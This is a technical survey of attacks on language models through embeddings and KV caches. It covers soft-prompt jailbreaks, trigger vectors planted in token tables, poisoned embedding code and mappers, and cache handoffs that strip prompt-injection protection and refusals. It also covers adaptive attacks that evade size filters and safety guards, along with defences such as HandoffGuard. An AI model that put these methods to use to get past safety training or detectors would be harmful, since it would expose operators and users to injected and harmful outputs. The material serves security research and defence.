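Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) improved the method in *Adaptive Prompt Embedding Optimization for LLM Jailbreaking* by making small changes to the embeddings of the request's existing words instead of adding vectors. They tested four open models on AdvBench, a standard set of 520 harmful requests, and counted a reply as harmful only if GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 both judged it so. The table also gives results for GCG, a widely used search over words, and for *Soft Prompt Threats* under the older refusal-phrase test.

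| Model | 2026 method, judged | *Soft Prompt Threats*, judged | *Soft Prompt Threats*, no refusal phrase | GCG, judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 78.7% | 46.2% | 69.8% | 29.0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 71.7% | 49.2% | 40.6% | 37.5% |
| Qwen3 4B | 72.7% | 18.3% | 18.9% | 8.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 75.6% | 18.1% | 82.7% | 23.5% |

On Llama 3.2, the older attack nearly always avoided refusal phrases but rarely produced a reply that both judges considered harmful. It also did worse there than GCG, so a search over vectors does not always beat a search over words, despite its theoretical advantage.

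Part of the 2026 method's lead comes from making up to four attempts at each request, changing the target after each failure. After the first attempt, it avoided refusal phrases less often than *Soft Prompt Threats* on three of the four models. The judges did not score first attempts separately, so it is unclear how much of the lead would remain with one attempt per request. On HarmBench, a second collection with 320 requests, the method succeeded on between 37.5% and 50.0% of requests and failed on 36.2% of them with all four models. All four models are small, and two date from 2023.

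The altered vectors stay so close to the originals that replacing each with the nearest row of the token table recovers the exact text of the request. A filter that reads this text would not detect the alteration, but it could still flag the request itself. The attacker needs white-box access to the model and a way to submit vectors instead of text.

### Testing whether a model has forgotten something

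Unlearning methods edit a trained model to remove particular information without retraining it from scratch. Schwinn and colleagues tested a version of Llama 2 that Microsoft researchers had edited to forget Harry Potter. The original model correctly answered 34.5% of 55 questions about the books, and the edited one 3.6%. The best soft prompt raised the edited model's score to 30.9%.

The comparison favoured the attack, which got credit for a question if any of several replies contained the answer, while the original model had one try. Sampling 100 replies per question from the edited model without a soft prompt produced the right answer for 27.8% of questions. Most of the apparent recovery therefore required only repeated sampling.

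Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models*, found a more basic problem with this kind of test, which is that soft prompts can make a model produce text it never learned. They trained soft prompts to elicit specific passages about invented authors. It took an average of 2.95 vectors with a Llama 2 model that had learned the passages, 3.06 to 3.40 with versions that had supposedly unlearned them, depending on the unlearning method, and 3.07 with a version that had never seen them, so an auditor could not have used these counts to tell the three kinds of model apart. In a further test, a single vector was enough to make a model output 150 random characters, and ten were enough for 400.

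This criticism applies less to the Harry Potter result. Chen, Xu and colleagues trained their vectors on the text they wanted to extract, whereas Schwinn and colleagues trained theirs on affirmative replies that did not contain the answer. A soft prompt trained on a quarter of the Harry Potter questions also worked on the others, with a success rate of 28.6%. The vectors could hardly have supplied those answers, so the edited model had probably kept some of the knowledge that the editing was meant to remove.

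Optimised text can cause the same confusion. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) discusses a 100-token prefix, optimised on fewer than ten examples, that raised an edited model's score on a biology test to nearly 55%. The prefix might have revived old knowledge or added new information. An auditor could run the same attack on a model that never learned the material to help determine which happened.

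### Vectors planted in a distributed model

A soft prompt normally works only where someone can submit vectors. Yang, Backes and colleagues (2024), in *SOS! Soft Prompt Attack Against Open-Source Large Language Models*, removed that limit by writing the trained vector into the model's token table, in the row for a trigger token. When anyone types the trigger, the ordinary lookup retrieves the vector. The attacker needs the weights of an open model and has to persuade other people to download the altered copy. Users also download copies modified by third parties. In March 2024, they downloaded one person's compressed version of Llama 2 about 248,000 times, compared with 1.4 million times for Meta's original.

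Yang and colleagues trained each vector on only ten examples. One vector made Vicuna 7B output a chosen false sentence for 999 of 1,000 prompts. Another made Mistral reveal its system prompt, the operator's hidden instructions, word for word in 98 of 100 tests. For jailbreaks, typing the trigger produced an answer to 96 of 100 harmful requests on Vicuna 7B and 60 on Llama 2, compared with 51 and 21 for GCG. However, GCG's task is harder because it must work on an unaltered model. Training several vectors and assigning them to a sequence of tokens raised the Llama 2 figure to 88.

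The attack changes no other weights, and a prompt without the trigger never uses the altered row. The altered models scored exactly the same as the originals on GLUE, a standard set of language tests. A buyer could find the changed row by comparing the token table with the publisher's, though this check has the same limits as it does for a modified encoder.

The attacker can choose the trigger after training, and so has some control over how easily it is detected. ONION, a defence that deletes words to which a language model assigns low probability in context, removed 99% of triggers when the trigger was "é" but as few as 3% when it was a phrase such as "Thanks." However, ordinary users will set off a common trigger by accident. Yang and colleagues also propose a benign version in which writers wrap their text in a "copyright token" that makes the model answer from other sources.

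In *Embedding Poisoning*, Yuan and colleagues add code to the model package that alters embeddings after the model has looked them up, so even the token table stays unchanged. The code changes one number in the vectors of words that carry the harmful meaning, such as "bomb". As the change grew, Llama 2 first refused the harmful question, then sometimes answered it, and finally could no longer identify what was being asked. The attacker searches beforehand for changes in the range where the model sometimes answers and stores them in the package, where the code applies them to matching requests.

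The search needs no gradients and took about 42 queries per request on average. The attacker must run the model with altered embeddings, distribute the package and get the victim to load it along with its code. The attack succeeded 96.43% of the time across six open models and 150 harmful requests. Yuan and colleagues describe this figure in one place as the highest rate, but their results show it is the average. The rate was above 98% on five of the six models, including 100% on Llama 2 7B, and much lower on Gemma 7B.

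The 96.43% figure comes from searching separately for each test request, so it doesn't show how often stored changes would match requests that users phrase in their own way. The same classifiers determined when the search stopped and whether the attack had succeeded. With dozens of randomly sampled replies per request, some successes could be classifier errors or answers the model would occasionally have given without the attack. An attacker whose code runs on the victim's computer can do far worse than weaken a model's refusals, which is reason enough to inspect any code that comes with a model.

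### The option of retraining the model

A person who runs an open model on their own computer can remove its refusals by fine-tuning it, so they do not need any of these techniques. For them, a soft prompt attack is mainly a way to get the same result with fewer resources. Chen, Xu and colleagues similarly describe soft prompt attacks as an extreme form of prompt tuning.

The objection is weaker when somebody else runs the model. People who share soft prompts, for example, are suppliers, just as people who share adapters are. A soft prompt of 80 vectors for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model is about 0.66 megabytes, and the user who installs it adds those vectors to every request. The words nearest to the vectors may not reveal what they do. The SOS results show that one vector can hold a damaging instruction, but Yang and colleagues did not train a soft prompt that performs an advertised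 task well and misbehaves only on a trigger. That combination might need more vectors or more training data.

Developers can also use the attack to test their own models. A defence that withstands the best possible vector attack also withstands every text attack of the same length. A defence that withstands every text attack may still fail against vectors, because a harmful soft prompt may have no equivalent in text. Easley and Farquhar (2025), in *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, use vector attacks as an upper limit on what an attacker could do. Their defence trains a model to represent a harmful instruction internally as if it were a similar harmless one. They varied the attacker's control from 1/32 of the numbers in each embedding to all of them. The strongest version of their defence blocked more attacks at full control than the other defences they tested did at 1/32. Real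 searches can miss the best attack, so such a test only estimates the upper limit.

Hosted servers that accept embeddings are the clearest case in which retraining a model is no substitute for attacking through embeddings. The attacker can download the same open model but cannot change the operator's copy, which may have private instructions or access to private documents. vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running language models, can accept embeddings. According to vLLM's *Prompt Embedding Inputs*, a client can mix them with text anywhere in a conversation, including in the system message. The feature is off by default.

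NVIDIA's *Prompt Embeddings*, which documents a commercial server built on vLLM, recommends the feature for privacy because an application can convert sensitive text into embeddings before sending it. The server may then report zero prompt tokens, so an operator monitoring token counts would see little sign of unusual activity. The design places a proxy between the client and the server to convert text into embeddings, but it also lets clients submit their own. Outside users are therefore not limited to sending rows of the token table, as they would be if the proxy accepted only text.

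The vector that SOS writes into the token table should have the same effect if a client sends it directly, because the model's layers receive the same numbers. A vector trained to reveal system prompts might therefore work on any application that runs the same model and passes its users' embeddings to it. Yang and colleagues did not test sending the vector directly.

An attacker needs to train the soft prompt on the model they want to attack. In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) trained soft prompts of 80 vectors to jailbreak one model and tried them on others with embeddings of the same width. The soft prompts mostly failed to make the other models more harmful, although text jailbreaks often transfer.

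They explain the difference with a simple model whose output is w · φ(x), where φ(x) is its internal vector for the input x and w is a list of weights. A second model can rotate all its internal vectors and adjust its weights to match, so that it gives the same output for every x. Any altered input therefore affects both models equally. But adding a vector δ to the internal vectors changes the first output by w · δ and the second by w · Qδ, where Q is a rotation. If w and δ are both (1, 0) and Q turns vectors by 90 degrees, the first output changes by 1 and the second does not change. With a random rotation in 4,096 dimensions, the best δ for the first model has on average about 1% as much effect on the second, and is as likely to lower the output as to raise it.

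Soft prompts did transfer between models whose internal vectors were closely aligned. A server running an unmodified open model is therefore the easiest target, and a lightly fine-tuned version of it may be vulnerable too. Gupta and colleagues offer the same explanation for the poor transfer of image jailbreaks, since language models receive images as vectors.

### The memory flaws in vLLM

Accepting embeddings also exposed vLLM to a conventional software attack. *CVE-2025-62164 Detail*, a November 2025 entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, describes a flaw in versions from 0.10.2 until 0.11.1. Clients send embeddings to vLLM as PyTorch tensors, which are arrays of numbers. A tensor can be sparse, listing only the non-zero values and their positions. Before using a sparse tensor, vLLM expands it into a full array by writing each value at its listed position.

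PyTorch can check that every position lies inside the array, but leaves this check off by default to save time, and vLLM did not turn it on. A client could therefore send a tensor with a position outside the array and make the server write to memory there. This could crash the server and might let the attacker run code on it. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-62164* rates the flaw "important" rather than "moderate", partly because an attacker could reach it over a network without logging in.

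Version 0.11.1 addressed the problem by turning the feature off by default. In January 2026, the developers acknowledged in vLLM's *Missing validation of multimodal embeddings leading to DoS and potential RCE* (2026) that operators who turned it back on were still exposed. Version 0.13.0 added the missing check. The remaining flaw got its own entry in June, NVD's *CVE-2026-56340* (2026), which states that the first fix had not addressed the root cause.

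The added check had a gap because PyTorch's setting for it applies to the whole running program, not to one tensor. vLLM switched the setting on, expanded the tensor, and restored the previous setting. When several sets of embeddings arrived together, vLLM could process them at the same time, so finishing one could switch the check off before another had been checked. NVD's *CVE-2026-73557 Detail* (2026), published in August, lists this flaw in versions from 0.20.2rc0 until 0.26.0, which fixed it. The entry gives a medium severity score of 6.3 and, unlike the original entry, does not mention possible code execution. The attack again worked only if the operator had enabled the feature.

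All three flaws are in the server software, and the damage happens before the language model processes the embeddings. An attacker can therefore exploit them without knowing the model's weights, and safety training would not prevent this. A soft prompt that overrides refusals instead acts on the model itself. It can be an ordinary tensor with the correct shape and no false positions, so it can pass version 0.26.0's checks. vLLM's documentation says operators should enable the feature only "for trusted users", which limits both kinds of attack, but the stated reason is that embeddings of the wrong shape may crash the server.

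## Caches handed from one language model to another

Soft prompts enter a language model below its first layer, and the model computes everything above that itself. A KV cache from another model replaces part of this computation in every layer. To write the next token, each attention head compares a query vector q with the stored keys k₁, …, kₙ and blends the stored values:

output = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

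The weights add up to 1, and wᵢ grows with the dot product q · kᵢ. The keys therefore determine which earlier tokens influence the answer, and the values determine what each token contributes. A model that receives a cache uses these keys and values and never processes the tokens they were computed from.

### Why agents exchange caches

Prefill, the step in which a model reads its input, takes more computation for longer texts and larger models. A system that switches models during a long conversation must repeat it at every switch. *Cross-Model KV Cache Transfer in LLM Families* (Heo, Shafipour and colleagues, 2026) measures how much time NVIDIA's method for avoiding this repetition could save. Qwen3 32B took about 7 seconds to read 32,768 tokens, while translating the cache of Qwen3 14B, which had already read them, took 0.28 seconds.

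Caches can also replace the messages that agents write to each other. Writing is slow because a model produces one token at a time, and a written message leaves out much of what the model computed. In *Cache-to-Cache*, Fu, Min and colleagues (2025) trained a small network that translates one model's cache and adds it to another's. Accuracy was about 3% to 5% higher than when the first model wrote an analysis for the second, and answers arrived 2.5 times as fast on average.

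Another experiment by Fu and colleagues helps explain why a cache can be more useful than the text it covers. They had a model read several worked examples followed by a question, then deleted the examples' part of the cache. Although the remaining part covered only the question's tokens, accuracy was 62.3%, compared with 58.4% when the model had read the question alone. Keeping the examples' part gave 63.4%. Two caches for the same question can therefore lead to different answers, so an operator cannot learn everything a cache contains from a log of the text.

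### How a mapper translates a cache

*DroidSpeak* (Liu, Huang and colleagues) extended cache sharing from copies of one model to differently fine-tuned versions of it. Sharing caches between models of different sizes requires a mapper, because the models have different numbers of layers and represent the same content with different vectors.

To fit a mapper, Heo and colleagues ran 500 educational web texts through both models, which gave them pairs of caches for the same tokens. For each layer of the target, the model that will answer, they selected the layers of the source, the model that read the text, that best predicted it. They then fitted

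k̂ = xW + b

where x contains the source's keys from the selected layers and k̂ is the predicted target key. The matrix W and the offset b minimise the squared error, with a small penalty on large weights. This is ridge regression, which has an exact solution and needs no gradient-based training. Each attention head in the target gets its own W for keys and another for values.

For example, suppose each key has two numbers, b = 0, the source's key (1, 0) corresponds to the target's (0, 2), and (0, 1) corresponds to (−1, 0). The mapper then turns (3, 1) into (−1, 6). The models also rotate each key by an angle that depends on the token's position, so the mapper undoes the source's rotation, maps the key, and then applies the target's rotation.

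When Qwen3 14B handed its cache to Qwen3 32B, the larger model kept 98% of its normal accuracy, averaged over five benchmarks. With a cache from Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B kept 73% overall but only 18% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. In two pairs of Ministral models, the receiving model kept less than 45%. Baser and colleagues later traced one of these two failures to the handling of positions, and got nearly normal scores on a general knowledge test after correcting the error.

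Across 12 transfers, the closeness of the translated keys to the target's own keys did not predict how much accuracy the target kept on a test of everyday reasoning (correlation −0.20), so a close match is weak evidence that the target will behave normally. An error in a translated key matters only if it changes the key's dot products with the target's queries. Similarity between the resulting attention outputs was a better predictor, with a correlation of 0.57.

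Some newer mappers learn from the target's predictions as well as its cache. *Translating KV Caches Between Hybrid-Attention Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a text containing "The access code is 7314". One copy of the target reads the text, and another receives the translated cache. Both continue the phrase "The code is", and training adjusts the mapper until their predictions agree. *On the Opportunities and Challenges of Prefill-to-Autoregressive Cross-Model Transfer* (2026) describes KV-Lingo, a linear mapper that starts from a plain least-squares fit and is then trained this way. *BridgeKV* (2026) leaves both models unchanged and trains the mapper to make a small target's predictions match those of a large source, so that the large model's accuracy carries over. Such a mapper might also carry over the source's readiness to comply with or refuse requests.

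Other mappers connect models from different companies, whose tokenizers split text differently. *Swarm Telepathy* (2026) introduced one called SwaT. When Ministral 3 8B passed its cache to Llama 3.2 11B, the Llama model's accuracy on medical questions was 59.6%, compared with 59.8% when it read the questions itself. On MATH-500, a harder mathematics test, using the cache lowered its accuracy from 49.0% to 33.2%. A different design, in *KV Cache Translation across Heterogeneous Large Language Models* (2026), kept 95.0% of normal accuracy on questions with a fixed set of answers. These tests all measure usefulness, and a mapper can pass them without preserving the target's refusals or resistance to planted instructions.

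### When another model reads the untrusted data

Meta-SecAlign-8B, a fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B, is good at resisting prompt injections hidden in documents. Its prompt format marks untrusted data separately, and it was trained to ignore instructions in that data.

Baser and colleagues tested this hardened model paired with a smaller subagent, Llama 3.2 3B. The subagent processed the user's task and the untrusted document, and a mapper translated its cache for Meta-SecAlign. The attacker could write only the document and needed no knowledge of the models or the mapper.

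The experiments used two sets of tasks. The first contained 208 tasks from AlpacaFarm, each tried with eight versions of the attack. The planted instruction asked for a fixed word, and the attack succeeded if the reply began with that word. The second contained 3,000 items from TaskTracker, with planted instructions that included coding requests and harmful questions. A language model judged whether the reply carried them out.

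| Model that read the data | Model that answered | AlpacaFarm | TaskTracker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardened 8B | Hardened 8B | 0.4% | 2.1% |
| Ordinary 8B | Ordinary 8B | 34.7% | 24.8% |
| Ordinary 8B, no mapper | Hardened 8B | 31.9% | 19.7% |
| 3B, linear mapper | Hardened 8B | 29.7% | 12.4% |
| 3B, SwaT | Hardened 8B | 29.1% | 6.7% |
| 3B, SwaT fitted on chats | Hardened 8B | 44.2% | 17.6% |
| 3B, neural-network mapper fitted on chats | Hardened 8B | 1.9% | 20.1% |

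The no-mapper test separates translation errors from the effect of having another model read the data. Meta-SecAlign can use its parent model's caches unchanged, and when it did, it kept its normal knowledge and mathematics scores but lost nearly all its protection against injections on AlpacaFarm. When it read the data itself, it cut successful injections there by 34.3 percentage points compared with the parent model. When the parent read the data, the reduction was only 2.8 points. On TaskTracker, the reduction fell from 22.7 points to 5.1.

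The protection therefore comes mostly from how the hardened model represents the data as it reads. Having that model generate the final answer gives little protection if a weaker model has already encoded the planted instruction as keys and values.

The 1.9% rate in the last row does not show that this mapper preserved the defence, because the hardened model refused the whole request on 46% to 69% of prompts for one kind of attack, and the same mapper gave the highest rate on TaskTracker. Some of the lower TaskTracker rates may also come from information lost when the cache was translated, since several mappers reduced successful injections on the ordinary model too.

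Baser and colleagues used mappers fitted for the ordinary Llama model. Fitting a mapper on Meta-SecAlign, with examples of marked untrusted data, might preserve more of Meta-SecAlign's protection, but the no-mapper result suggests this would not be enough. The main agent could also read the user's instruction itself and accept a cache only for the document. No published mapper supports this, and the weaker reader would still process the document.

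### Handoffs and harmful requests

Refusals depend on how a model represents a request, so a handoff can change them too. Baser and colleagues tested this in 24 settings, combining three model pairs, four mapper types and two collections of text for fitting the mappers. In each pair, a smaller model read the request and a larger one answered. The pairs were Qwen3 14B and 32B, Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B, and Ministral 3 8B and 14B. The mappers were SwaT, NVIDIA's linear mapper, a neural-network version of NVIDIA's mapper, and the mapper from *CacheBridge* (2026). The text collections were educational web pages and chats.

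Even with two ordinary, safety-trained models and plainly worded requests, the handoff significantly increased harmful answers in 13 of the 24 settings, by up to 24.6 percentage points. In seven of those 13, the larger model also gave harmful answers significantly more often than the smaller model did alone, so the smaller model's weaker refusals don't fully explain the increase.

Four mappers for the Llama pair instead reduced harmful answers. Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to 30.0% of the 240 HarmBench requests when it read them itself, but to only 14.2% through the linear mapper fitted on web pages. Through these four mappers, the model refused between 4.8% and 7.2% of safe prompts, compared with 6.8% normally, so it was not simply refusing everything. Only two of the four improvements persisted when the model sampled its answers instead of always choosing the most likely token.

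A mapper that improves safety in this test can still be open to attack. Baser and colleagues replaced the smaller model with a publicly available version with its refusals removed. They kept the same target and mapper, and the attacker did not need the mapper's weights. The linear Llama mapper had reduced harmful answers to 14.2%, but with the replacement model the rate rose to 51.3%.

This attack worked in all 24 settings, raising the rate of harmful answers by 16.3 to 45.4 percentage points over the target's own rate. On StrongREJECT, a different set of harmful requests, the increase was 16.0 to 64.9 percentage points. The targets complied with at most 2.2% of those requests when they read them directly, so their high normal rates on HarmBench do not explain the result. The attack also worked in all 24 settings when the larger model read and the smaller one answered.

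Qwen3 32B kept most of its general ability with the altered source, scoring 69.4% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and 76.8% on GSM8K. Its normal scores were 79.2% and 92.0%, but ordinary handoffs alone lowered them to 71.0–73.4% on MMLU and 79.2–87.6% on GSM8K. An operator used to the scores from ordinary handoffs could see a further drop of only a few points and might not suspect that someone had replaced the source.

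An attacker who has a model without refusals can already ask it harmful questions directly. The handoff gives them answers from a larger model, but the largest target was only about twice the size of its source. Baser and colleagues did not measure how much better its harmful answers were. The result matters more to an operator who relies on the final model's safety training but gets the model that reads the input from another company or an unverified download.

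### Other ways to exploit a handoff

The handoff also helped several weaker attackers. One set of tests used published jailbreak templates, which wrap a harmful request in a scenario such as role-play. In the worst case, one template's success rate was 69.2 points higher through a SwaT mapper for the Llama pair than when sent directly to the target. Passing a request's cache back and forth between two ordinary models increased harmful answers in 16 settings. The models wrote nothing between these handoffs. In a real conversation they usually would, which could weaken or strengthen the effect.

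The text used to fit a mapper affected both attacks. With the linear Qwen mapper and the same number of source layers, role-play succeeded 49.7% of the time after fitting on web pages and 74.8% after fitting on chats. An operator building a chat service would naturally fit the mapper on chats, so tests on NVIDIA's published version could understate the risk.

An attacker with white-box access to both models and the mapper can search for added text that makes the target comply. With one Llama mapper, searching through the whole handoff succeeded on 92.5% of requests, compared with 37.5% for searching against the target alone. The advantage depended on the mapper. Searching through the handoff did significantly better in 11 of the 24 settings and slightly worse in four.

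A supplier can also plant a backdoor in the mapper, as with connectors and adapters. Baser and colleagues poisoned the data used to fit the linear Qwen mapper. When a request contained the trigger, the target gave harmful answers between 38.3% and 49.2% of the time, compared with 20.8% for the same requests through a clean mapper. Without the trigger, it gave harmful answers about 13% of the time with the poisoned mapper and 22% with the clean one, so someone comparing the two without knowing the trigger would probably choose the poisoned one. The poisoned mapper's fit was only slightly worse, and its knowledge and mathematics scores did not fall. CacheBridge was harder to poison, and on the Llama pair the poisoned version lost so much mathematical ability that a buyer could have noticed.

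Repeated handoffs can severely erode a model's abilities. After three handoffs through a CacheBridge mapper for Qwen, accuracy on GSM8K fell from about 91% to 8.0%, but accuracy on MMLU stayed at 71.2%. GSM8K requires several steps of written reasoning, while MMLU requires only a one-token answer, so an operator who monitors only short answers could miss the failure.

### Correcting a cache on arrival

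Baser and colleagues first tried two simpler defences. They added conversations containing refusals to the data used to fit the Qwen mapper. With an untrusted source, this reduced the rate of harmful answers from 51.6% to about 32%, still above the target's normal rate of 20.5% on those requests. They also tried VReparo, an existing method that moves received values closer to those the target would have computed. It worked well against jailbreak templates, but Qwen still gave harmful answers between 26.7% and 56.2% of the time when the source was untrusted.

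Their own defence, HandoffGuard, is a small network that changes every translated key and value before the target uses them. For a token's key k and value v in one layer, joined into a single vector [k; v], the correction is

[k; v] ← [k; v] + r U g(D[k/‖k‖; v/‖v‖])

The matrix D reduces the scaled key and value to 64 numbers, g is a simple nonlinear function, and U expands the result back to the original size. The factor r scales the correction to the size of the token's vectors. U starts at zero, so the guard changes nothing before training.

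Baser and colleagues recorded how the target model replied to 1,000 harmful, harmless and borderline prompts when it read them directly. They then trained the guard to make the target give the same replies from translated caches, some of which came from a source model without refusals. This objective does not reward refusal in itself, so harmless requests should still get their normal answers. The standard guard trains only on these caches, while a stricter version also trains on caches from prompts whose embeddings the researchers altered to encourage compliance.

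The table shows the share of HarmBench requests that received harmful answers. In the last column, the attacker fine-tuned the untrusted source while running it through the strict guard.

| Models | Target reads the request | Untrusted source, no guard | Standard guard | Strict guard | Strict guard, source trained against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B to 32B | 18.8% | 60.4% | 23.3% | 16.2% | 87.5% |
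| Llama 3.2 3B to 3.1 8B | 30.0% | 51.7% | 26.7% | 14.6% | 75.0% |
| Ministral 3 8B to 14B | 25.0% | 57.1% | 26.2% | 9.2% | 73.3% |

The standard guard brought the rate close to normal or below it. It lowered MMLU scores by at most 1.8 points compared with an unguarded handoff and hardly affected refusals of safe prompts. The strict guard caused unnecessary refusals. On Llama, it rejected 14.0% of safe test prompts, compared with 6.8% normally, and 87.4% of harmless requests phrased as role-play.

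For the Ministral pair, the guard has about 10 million parameters and the mapper has about a billion. On long prompts, the guard took 3.6% to 8.2% of the time the target model would have needed to process the prompt. NVIDIA's linear mapper took about 4% of the processing time at 32,768 tokens. Adding a guard might therefore double or triple the time a handoff takes while preserving most of the time saved, although these figures come from different experiments.

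The good results in the table come from the untrusted models that Baser and colleagues used in training, and they make no claim about other models. When they switched the Qwen pair's mapper to CacheBridge, the strict guard reduced harmful answers only from 55.0% to 33.8%, and they had to retrain it to reach 19.6%. On Llama, one jailbreak template worked more often with a guard than against the target alone.

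HandoffGuard also failed to restore Meta-SecAlign's ability to ignore planted instructions while completing the user's task. The strict guard reduced successful injections to zero by making the model refuse 94% of the inputs containing an injection, and the model also refused 18% of clean inputs. With the standard guard, the model refused no clean inputs, but 10.0% of injections succeeded.

The attack in the last column required the guard's weights and only 300 training steps. A source fine-tuned the same way but without access to the guard produced harmful answers just 12.1% of the time on Qwen and 9.2% on Llama. To find out why, Baser and colleagues examined a direction in the target's internal vectors associated with refusal. An ordinary untrained source weakened the signal in this direction, and the guard restored it. The source trained against the guard left the signal strong but made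 the target begin its reply with an agreeable phrase and then continue to comply. They conclude that operators must keep the guard's weights secret and that a guard cannot replace checking who produced the cache.

### Corrupted caches between copies of one model

In *When Latent Agents Lie* (June 2026), Brito and Baquero ran every agent on the same model, mostly Qwen3 4B, so they didn't need a mapper. Several specialists each received part of the evidence for a question. Each sent a coordinator a short written statement and its complete KV cache, and the coordinator produced the answer. In the comparison system, the coordinator received only the written statements.

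On 65 questions from the HiddenBench benchmark, 22 answers exactly matched the reference answer with caches and 15 did with text, giving exact-match scores of 0.338 and 0.231. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.015 to +0.231 (p = 0.1435), so the difference could be due to chance. F1, which gives credit for partly correct answers, was 0.486 with caches and 0.369 with text, and the confidence interval for that difference only just excludes zero.

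The evidence for caches is stronger in larger tests. Qwen3 8B scored 0.415 on the same questions with caches and 0.262 with text, and the p-value fell to 0.0309. On 7,405 questions from HotPotQA, which require combining facts from several passages, the smaller model scored 0.450 with caches and 0.244 with text. Part of this benefit may come from passing on more evidence, because the written statements were short and each cache covered everything a specialist had read. The caches also took up far more space than the text, averaging 279 megabytes per HiddenBench question.

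Brito and Baquero then corrupted the cache of one specialist per question. The specialists had reasoned for five steps in vectors rather than words, and the attacks changed only the cache entries for those steps. Replacing these entries with random values or multiplying them by eight reduced the exact-match score from 0.323 to zero. Reversing their signs did not lower the score, which was 0.354. The specialist's written statement could remain plausible despite the corruption, and a filter that checked only these statements did not restore normal performance.

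A filter based on key size did much better, but Brito and Baquero chose its threshold after seeing the data. The filter compared the size of each specialist's keys with those of the other specialists and rejected at most one specialist whose keys were more than 25% larger than the median. It caught all 65 corrupted caches in both the random and the multiplication attack without rejecting an honest one, and the scores recovered. Because it rejects at most one specialist, it can't remove both if two are compromised.

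An attacker who knew about the filter defeated it by keeping the keys at their usual size and using gradients to make the correct answer less likely. The filter missed all 65 altered caches, and exact match fell from 0.323 to 0.077. On 100 HotPotQA questions, the filter again missed every attack, and the score fell from 0.470 to 0.160. A filter trained to recognise harmful caches did no better than dropping specialists at random when an attacker optimised against it. The system scored 0.092 with that filter and 0.108 with random dropping.

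To carry out the adaptive attack, an attacker needs the coordinator's weights, the ability to rewrite a specialist's cache, and the correct answer to each question. Changes made for one question worked poorly on others, and a single change applied to every question did no harm. Brito and Baquero therefore demonstrated a serious failure when the attacker has this much access, but not a practical attack by an ordinary user. They recommend authenticating caches in transit instead of looking for unusual values, but authentication doesn't protect against a compromised sender.

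### Attack directions taken from text attacks

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Out of Sight, Not Out of Mind*, also studied several agents running on one model, but they tried to reproduce the effect of a text attack without its words. They ran each question once normally and once with malicious text, and kept the cases where only the attacked run gave a wrong answer. They computed a direction d from the difference between the two sets of internal vectors, then added αd to the vectors of a clean run, where α sets the strength of the change.

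On GSM8K, the clean system answered 87.0% of questions correctly. With one way of estimating d, changing the caches passed between agents reduced accuracy to between 43.4% and 49.6%, while changing an agent's own internal vectors left it between 69.3% and 87.3%. Handoffs were usually more vulnerable, but on a programming test, one change to an agent's own vectors reduced accuracy to 3.1%, while changing the cache that the same agent passed on left it at 46.3%.

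These figures are the strongest results from a search over layers and values of α that excluded settings in which the model's output broke down. The median accuracy over all valid settings that changed both keys and values was 81.0%, so most of these attacks did much less damage. Directions estimated on one set of GSM8K questions also worked on others, where changing the caches caused 92% of the original drop in accuracy.

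Random changes of the same strength, in the same places, left accuracy between 72.3% and 90.4%. In Brito and Baquero's system, random values of normal size did no harm, and the random values that caused complete collapse were unusually large. Both studies therefore suggest that a system can tolerate many small random errors in a cache but remain vulnerable to changes of similar size in a well-chosen direction.

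Wang, Huang and colleagues also tested a detector that compares the sizes of vectors in different layers with those from clean runs. It caught 84.9% of one type of cache attack at the lowest strength and 94.4% at twice that strength, with false alarms on about 4% of clean runs. They did not design their attacks to avoid detection. The failure of the size filter in *When Latent Agents Lie* gives reason to doubt that these rates would hold against an attacker who tried to evade the detector.

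These two studies assume a very different attacker from the one in the work by Baser and colleagues. The attacker in the studies by Wang, Huang and colleagues needs access to saved internal vectors and permission to change new ones, which someone who had compromised the servers might have. Both studies measured only wrong answers and did not test jailbreaks. Baser and colleagues got large effects from a planted document or a replacement source model, without editing any cache directly. These requirements are weaker, so the results are more relevant to systems that combine models from different suppliers.

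### How close these designs are to use

According to Baser and colleagues, serving systems already move KV caches between machines that run the same model and reuse them for later requests. Attacks on this kind of reuse are therefore closer to current practice. *HijackKV* (2026) describes an attack on systems that reuse cached passages at new positions in a prompt, and reports that it still works when the system recomputes part of the cache. *KVShareArena* (2026), a benchmark for cache reuse, warns that a model receiving a cache from another party cannot easily verify it.

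Cross-model cache transfer is newer. In September 2026, *CacheBridge* described itself as the first serving system to use it to speed up workloads that combine different models. By November, Baser and colleagues had cited a company that offers cache translation as a hosted service, including mappers fitted on customers' data. But they note that current coding assistants delegate work to subagents in text.

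None of the three attack studies tested a commercial service. Baser and colleagues used open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, and the other two studies mainly used a model with 4 billion. Fitting a mapper requires access to both models' caches, and companies that keep their weights private have little reason to give outsiders that access. The first users of mappers are therefore likely to be operators of open models or companies switching between their own models.

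## Data hidden inside embeddings

A search engine needs only the approximate direction of a document's vector, but the vector may contain thousands of numbers. An attacker can use the spare precision to store unrelated information. The model that receives the vector doesn't have to read this information or respond to it.

Counting gives an upper limit on how much text a vector can hold. A vector of d numbers with b bits each can take 2ᵈᵇ different values. With a vocabulary of |V| tokens, there are |V|ᴸ possible texts of L tokens. If a model always produces the same text from the same vector, it can't produce more texts than there are vectors, so covering every text of length L requires |V|ᴸ ≤ 2ᵈᵇ. Taking logarithms gives

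L ≤ d·b / log₂|V|

Kuratov and colleagues calculate a limit on how many tokens one input vector can encode. In Llama 3.2 1B, an input vector has 2,048 numbers of 16 bits each, or 32,768 bits in total. Each token from a vocabulary of 128,256 takes up to 16.97 bits, so the limit is about 1,931 tokens. Llama 3.1 8B has vectors twice as long, so its limit is about 3,862 tokens.

A receiver may not be able to use every bit of an embedding, since changing the last digit of one number usually has no effect. *Tools Need Not Speak in Text* (2026), which proposes giving agents tool results as vectors, therefore counts only the effective dimensions and the levels a receiver can tell apart in each. For example, 256 effective dimensions with four levels each would hold 512 bits, or about 30 tokens.

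### Filling one vector with text

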